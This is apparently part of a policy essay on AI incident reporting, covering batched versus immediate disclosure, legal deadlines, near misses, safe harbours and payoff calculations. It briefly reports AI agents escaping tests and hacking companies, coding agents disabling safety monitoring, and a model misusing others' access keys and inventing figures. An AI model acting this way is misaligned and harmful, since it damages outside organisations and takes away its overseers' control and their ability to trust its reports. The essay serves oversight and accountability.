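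An AI developer's report would need a publication date fixed in advance, so that the developer couldn't choose it after seeing the results. Missing that date should count as a breach in itself. The report would also need to use the framework and incident definitions that applied when the period began. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission define material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures and errors that require widespread customer remediation. A clear definition would leave the developer less room to reclassify an incident once it knew the total number of incidents. But a safety report would need a lower threshold than a report for investors, or it would again leave out most minor failures.

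The report should list every incident that meets the definition, with its date, type and severity, not just the total. Customers could then see whether one fault had caused many failures. The report should also give a denominator, such as the number of conversations or tasks the model handled. Suppose a careful developer averages 25 incidents a quarter and customers begin to use its model 20% more. It will then average 30, the same as the careless developer in the earlier example, and will reach the cutoff of 34 in 26% of quarters instead of 5%. A cutoff based on incidents per million conversations would avoid penalising it for growth.

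Someone other than the developer has to check that the count is complete. Checking only the listed incidents wouldn't reveal missing ones, so an auditor could start with incidents that outsiders reported and look for them in the log. If the developer had left out one in ten incidents at random, checking 30 of the outside reports would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one omission. A developer might leave out only the incidents that nobody else knew about, so the auditor would also need access to the system's original records. Proof of deliberate omission would be nearly perfect evidence of misconduct, and the audience shouldn't wait for the next report to act on it.

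Finally, the audience needs to announce in advance how it will respond. Thousands of separate customers can't easily agree on a rule, but a government department or a large corporate customer could put one in its contract. For the twelve sealed tests described earlier, the contract could let the customer leave only after four or more failures. The contract should come up for renewal soon after the report, while the customer can still act on the results. The pairs in the Tilburg experiment cooperated far more when they could talk before playing, which suggests that an agreed rule would also help each side trust the other.

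Only the sealed tests would benefit from being held back for such a report, because the developer already knows what is in its own incident log. The developer could publish each log entry earlier and still include it in the periodic report, where customers could compare complete records.

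## Immediate disclosure of AI incidents

Serious AI incidents have their own reporting deadlines, most of them days or hours, so the people affected don't have to wait for the next scheduled report. Applying the theory of batching to these notices is again an inference. The theory also leaves out one of the main reasons to report quickly, which is that some harm grows while nobody knows about it.

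### Deadlines for reporting an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York will have the same 24-hour limit from 1 January 2027, but its ordinary deadline will be only 72 hours. The 72 hours begin when the developer concludes that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the National Law Review. So a developer can't wait to report until it finishes investigating, but it can amend the report when it learns more.

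Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must report an incident within a set number of days after becoming aware of it. The limits include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if nobody has lost data, money or anything else an existing rule covers.

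The White House tried to fill this gap in October 2026. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the live one when the practice form failed to load. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic's notice, President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that all developers immediately disclose and correct such incidents. It described this as a national security obligation but named no penalty for noncompliance, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A month later, officials were still working on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI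 task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

| Rule | Time limit | Counting from | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Reasonable belief, or discovery of the danger | The state's DIGIT office, or a suitable authority for imminent danger | From 1 January 2027 |
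| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cyber breach, 15 for other serious harm | Awareness | AI Office and national authorities | Voluntary |
| US securities rules | Four business days | Decision that a cyber incident is material | Investors and the public | In force for listed companies |
| White House task force | Immediately | Not specified | Federal government | No stated penalty |

These deadlines apply only to events that meet a rule's definition of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said that even this fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to the GovAI brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

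### Near misses

On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices with a much wider scope. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. For example, an agent might find a working password for another company's server just before its test run ends.

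The agencies ask developers to share both kinds of event with NIST and the NSA, and to give the public details as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. GovAI would go further and extend the mandatory regimes to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

Near misses could provide far more evidence than serious incidents because they happen more often. Suppose a careful developer averages four a year and a careless one eight, and each sets its level of care once a year. With the payoffs used throughout (π = 1 and g = 0.5 a year), penalising each near miss separately would give very patient parties a payoff of 0.5. The payoff would rise to 0.97 if the audience considered a penalty only in years with nine or more near misses, which would happen in 2.1% of years for a careful developer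 and 41% for a careless one. Waiting for the yearly count would also do less harm than delaying disclosure of real incidents, provided engineers heard about the faults straight away.

But a developer has to notice a near miss before it can report one. If the careful developer notices 90% of its near misses and the careless one only 40%, the careful one will report an average of 3.6 a year and the careless one 3.2, so the audience would penalise good monitoring. Reports of near misses are therefore more useful for finding faults than for judging care, unless an outsider counts the near misses from the original records.

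### OpenAI's rolling reports

OpenAI used to publish many of its findings about misbehaving models in batches. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as writing that it had "often waited until we could collate several instances into one report", or had added the findings to the documents it publishes with new models. OpenAI called the result "less frequent than ideal".

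On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced a process for reporting cases of model misalignment as they arise. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behaviour it had observed in the previous six months. In one case, a model searched public code for other people's access keys, used them without permission, and then invented the earnings figures it had failed to find. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

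Under OpenAI's new process, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Employees who disagree with a decision not to publish can take it to senior leaders.

On 20 October, OpenAI added two cases in which coding agents inside the company had disabled safety monitoring, one on 3 October and one on 6 October. It had detected both on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News, so it published both within twelve business days of detection.

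More complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. They often involve other organisations. OpenAI has said that the attack on Hugging Face would have been one of these slower cases, according to KSL's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. So outsiders are most likely to have to wait for disclosure when an incident has affected one of them. OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. If it always issued that notice within a fixed time, customers would have less reason to wonder what it was holding back.

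According to the theory, OpenAI gives up little or nothing by publishing cases one at a time instead of in batches. It chose when to publish its old batches, so customers did not know when to expect the evidence. OpenAI also knew about the incidents before its customers did, which removes the gain from batching whenever a developer can quickly change how careful it is. Publishing cases individually lets readers learn about each fault sooner.

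The reports still can't show how careful OpenAI is. As KSL notes, the company has warned against using them to estimate how often misalignment occurs. A reader who sees two cases in October and none in November can't tell whether the models behaved better or OpenAI looked less closely.

### Why people need to know quickly

Prompt notice of an incident would be valuable even if it did not affect how careful developers are. Once an organisation knows that an AI agent has entered its systems, it can change its passwords, save its logs before they expire, and find out what the agent took.

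Other developers may have the same fault. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during security tests. Six days later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company in a test run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. A spokesperson for Irregular said the Meta case involved a problem Anthropic had already disclosed. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests run by Irregular. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), which lists these events, doesn't establish that Google's tests had the same fault. But a warning in May would at least have given Anthropic and Meta a reason to check their own tests.

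Some harm also can't be undone. A company can repair a hacked server, but it can't make a stolen file secret again. If an agent's advice endangers someone's life, a report made after the person dies is too late to help them.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how disclosure gets delayed. In the first, an OpenAI agent gained access on 18 June to public and non-public files in the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government portal with totals for health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI identified the incident in August, during a review of 50 petabytes of data that it had begun after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony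 Albanese criticised both the delay and how OpenAI had delivered the news, and an OpenAI executive acknowledged that the company should have been much faster.

In the other incident, Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic didn't detect the submission for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and told the police in early October.

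| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 18 June | 18 July |
| Developer finds it | August | 28 September |
| Developer tells those affected | 10 September | Early October |
| Public learns of it | 24 September | 9 October |
| Days from incident to discovery | 44 to 74 | 72 |
| Days from discovery to notice | 10 to 40 | 11 at most |

A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in Philadelphia, where the developer took ten weeks to find the incident and less than two to report it. In Australia, a 72-hour limit could have saved one to five weeks, if it had covered the incident. Faster warnings therefore depend as much on monitoring as on deadlines. A person reviewing the agent's work each evening might have caught the false tip before a detective could act on it.

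Neither incident seems to have done much damage, but that was partly luck. If the portal had held patients' records, the patients would not have known for twelve weeks that an AI agent had read them.

Organisations like these also don't benefit from cooperation between a developer and its customers. The payoffs in the earlier calculations go only to those two parties, and a police department with no connection to Anthropic is neither. According to a TechRadar article whose author co-founded a security company, four large developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised behaviour between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Better cooperation between a developer and its customers would not justify delaying disclosure to these outside parties.

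Even within the relationship, delaying disclosure of serious incidents brings little benefit. In the earlier example, a careful developer has one serious incident every ten years, and judging the developer on a yearly count instead of on single incidents raises the payoff by about 0.1 a year. If keeping each incident secret until the yearly report cost each side a year's profit, the loss would cancel the gain.

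### Why a first report may be wrong

A developer that reports an incident within hours often doesn't know what happened. It may not yet have found every system its agent reached, or it may blame the model for something an outside attacker did. The federal definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker caused by feeding the model hidden instructions, and investigators may need days to determine whether that happened.

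Penalties based on first reports would therefore hit careful developers more often. In the serious-incident example, each side loses 0.125 a year to mistaken penalties if customers react to each confirmed incident. If early notices also include one false alarm every ten years, however careful the developer is, the careful developer sends twice as many notices. The difference in the number of notices between careful and careless developers stays the same, so the loss doubles to 0.25.

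OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis before they are told of an incident, while others "just want to know as soon as we know", The Straits Times reported. OpenAI says that it contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is confident that an incident has occurred, but it hasn't committed to a deadline, so it decides for itself when it is confident enough. New York gives developers less room to wait because it requires a report once they reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and allows amendments later.

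### Why a developer may not look or tell

Quick penalties can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic discovered its three hacking cases after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a similar search. If a deadline runs from discovery, it never starts for a developer that doesn't search. A developer that loses customers with every discovery has a reason not to review its old records.

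A developer that has found an incident must then decide whether to report it. Suppose it would lose P in trust by reporting, and one in four hidden incidents eventually comes to light. The developer can expect to do better by reporting only if it would lose more than 4P by being caught hiding the incident.

Hoefer describes the legal side of this problem. A useful report covers what failed, what the engineers knew, and when they knew it. Other developers need those details to prevent the same failure, but a prosecutor or someone suing the company could use them as evidence against it.

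GovAI therefore proposes trying out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from certain penalties if it meets conditions such as reporting an incident promptly and in full. In the example, a safe harbour that halved the cost of a reported incident would also halve the penalty needed to deter concealment, from 4P to 2P.

But the same protection could make carelessness profitable. In the serious-incident example, a careless developer gains an extra half a year's profit each year but has 0.4 more incidents a year than a careful one. Carelessness is therefore profitable unless each incident costs the developer at least 1.25 years of profit. If a safe harbour reduced that cost to 0.625 years of profit, the careless developer would lose only 0.25 a year to the extra incidents and keep the other 0.25.

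A regulator could get around this by promising not to punish a developer for what its first report reveals, while still acting on the findings of a later investigation. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The EU's current rules don't require an outside investigation.

Making discovery more likely would encourage reporting without protecting anyone from the consequences of carelessness. If half of all hidden incidents were discovered instead of a quarter, the penalty needed to deter concealment would also fall from 4P to 2P. Outside researchers already find some hidden incidents, and organisations attacked by AI agents could reveal more if they were less afraid of being blamed for weak security.

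The US government has moved towards legal protection, though accounts differ on who would receive it. In October, the task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At a meeting on 12 November, its officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next twelve months. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes this as an incentive for AI companies to report critical incidents. But CNA describes protection for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks on themselves. *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (Geller) likewise describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed.

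Relief for developers would reduce what they lose by reporting an incident, but could weaken their reason to prevent it. Incidents would be harder for developers to hide if the relief went to their victims.

### Warning at once and judging later

A developer could immediately tell the people who can act on an incident, while its customers and regulators judge it on a longer record. Some specialists already treat these as separate tasks. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments from formally notifying an authority of a qualifying incident.

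A warning can be useful before anyone knows whom to blame. For example, on 28 September, the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government that AI agents had tried to hack into the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. Transluce couldn't confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, although they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. The government could still check its systems, and it reported no sign of a compromise. Customers who punished OpenAI that day would have been acting on much weaker evidence than the government was.

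Judging later makes the evidence more accurate. It also makes penalties more efficient, as batching does, but only if the developer can't quickly relax its safeguards when its own incident count is low.

Some decisions last longer, such as what to filter out of a model's training data. If the developer in the earlier example of minor incidents must set its level of care once for the whole quarter, the payoff is 0.88 even if everyone sees each incident on the day it happens, as long as nobody imposes a penalty before the quarterly count is complete.

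The arrangement needs several things to work:

- The developer has to know whom to contact. An email to a public mailbox may sit unread for days, so governments and large companies need an address that somebody watches.
- The first notice should contain what its recipient needs, such as the affected system, the times of access and the steps to take. An explanation of why the developer's safeguards failed can follow later.
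- Late notices need a penalty of their own. A developer's records can show when it found an incident and when it told the victim, so a missed deadline is close to perfect evidence.
- Someone independent has to keep every notice and amendment until the date of judgement. Otherwise the developer could correct its early reports only when the corrections helped it.
- Customers and regulators have to agree in advance when they will judge the record and what would count against the developer.

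### Whether alarm would defeat the arrangement

The public may react to an incident notice before the full record is available. Every notice can produce headlines, and a worried customer can cancel a subscription the same afternoon. The White House task force reacted to Anthropic's notice about the visa applications within a day.

Even mild alarm would be costly when minor incidents are frequent. Suppose each public notice in the quarterly example cost each side 0.1% of a year's profit, or about nine hours' worth. A careful developer with 100 incidents a year would lose 0.1 of a year's profit to alarm every year. Fear of alarm would deter some carelessness but would reduce the quarterly penalty only slightly, and the payoff would fall from 0.88 to 0.78. If each notice cost a little over three days' profit, the relationship would be worth nothing to either side.

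Alarm over rare incidents has little effect on a developer's average profit. A careful developer that has one incident every ten years could lose a month's profit each time and still lose less than 1% of its profit on average. Alarm is therefore a reason to hold back news of minor incidents until the periodic report, but not to delay a warning about a serious one.

Many warnings also don't need to be public on the first day. The hacked organisation and other developers with the same fault need to know, but most customers can do nothing about the hack or the fault. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if they choose not to be. Because a private warning can still leak, the developer should announce in advance that it warns victims privately and give a date for the public account.

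People may also be less alarmed by prompt notices than by late ones. Officials in both Australia and Philadelphia complained about how long they had waited for notice. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed the summer's incidents weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. We can't infer from these reactions how customers would respond to a developer that always reported within days. But a developer with a record of prompt and accurate notices has given its customers some reason not to panic at the next one.
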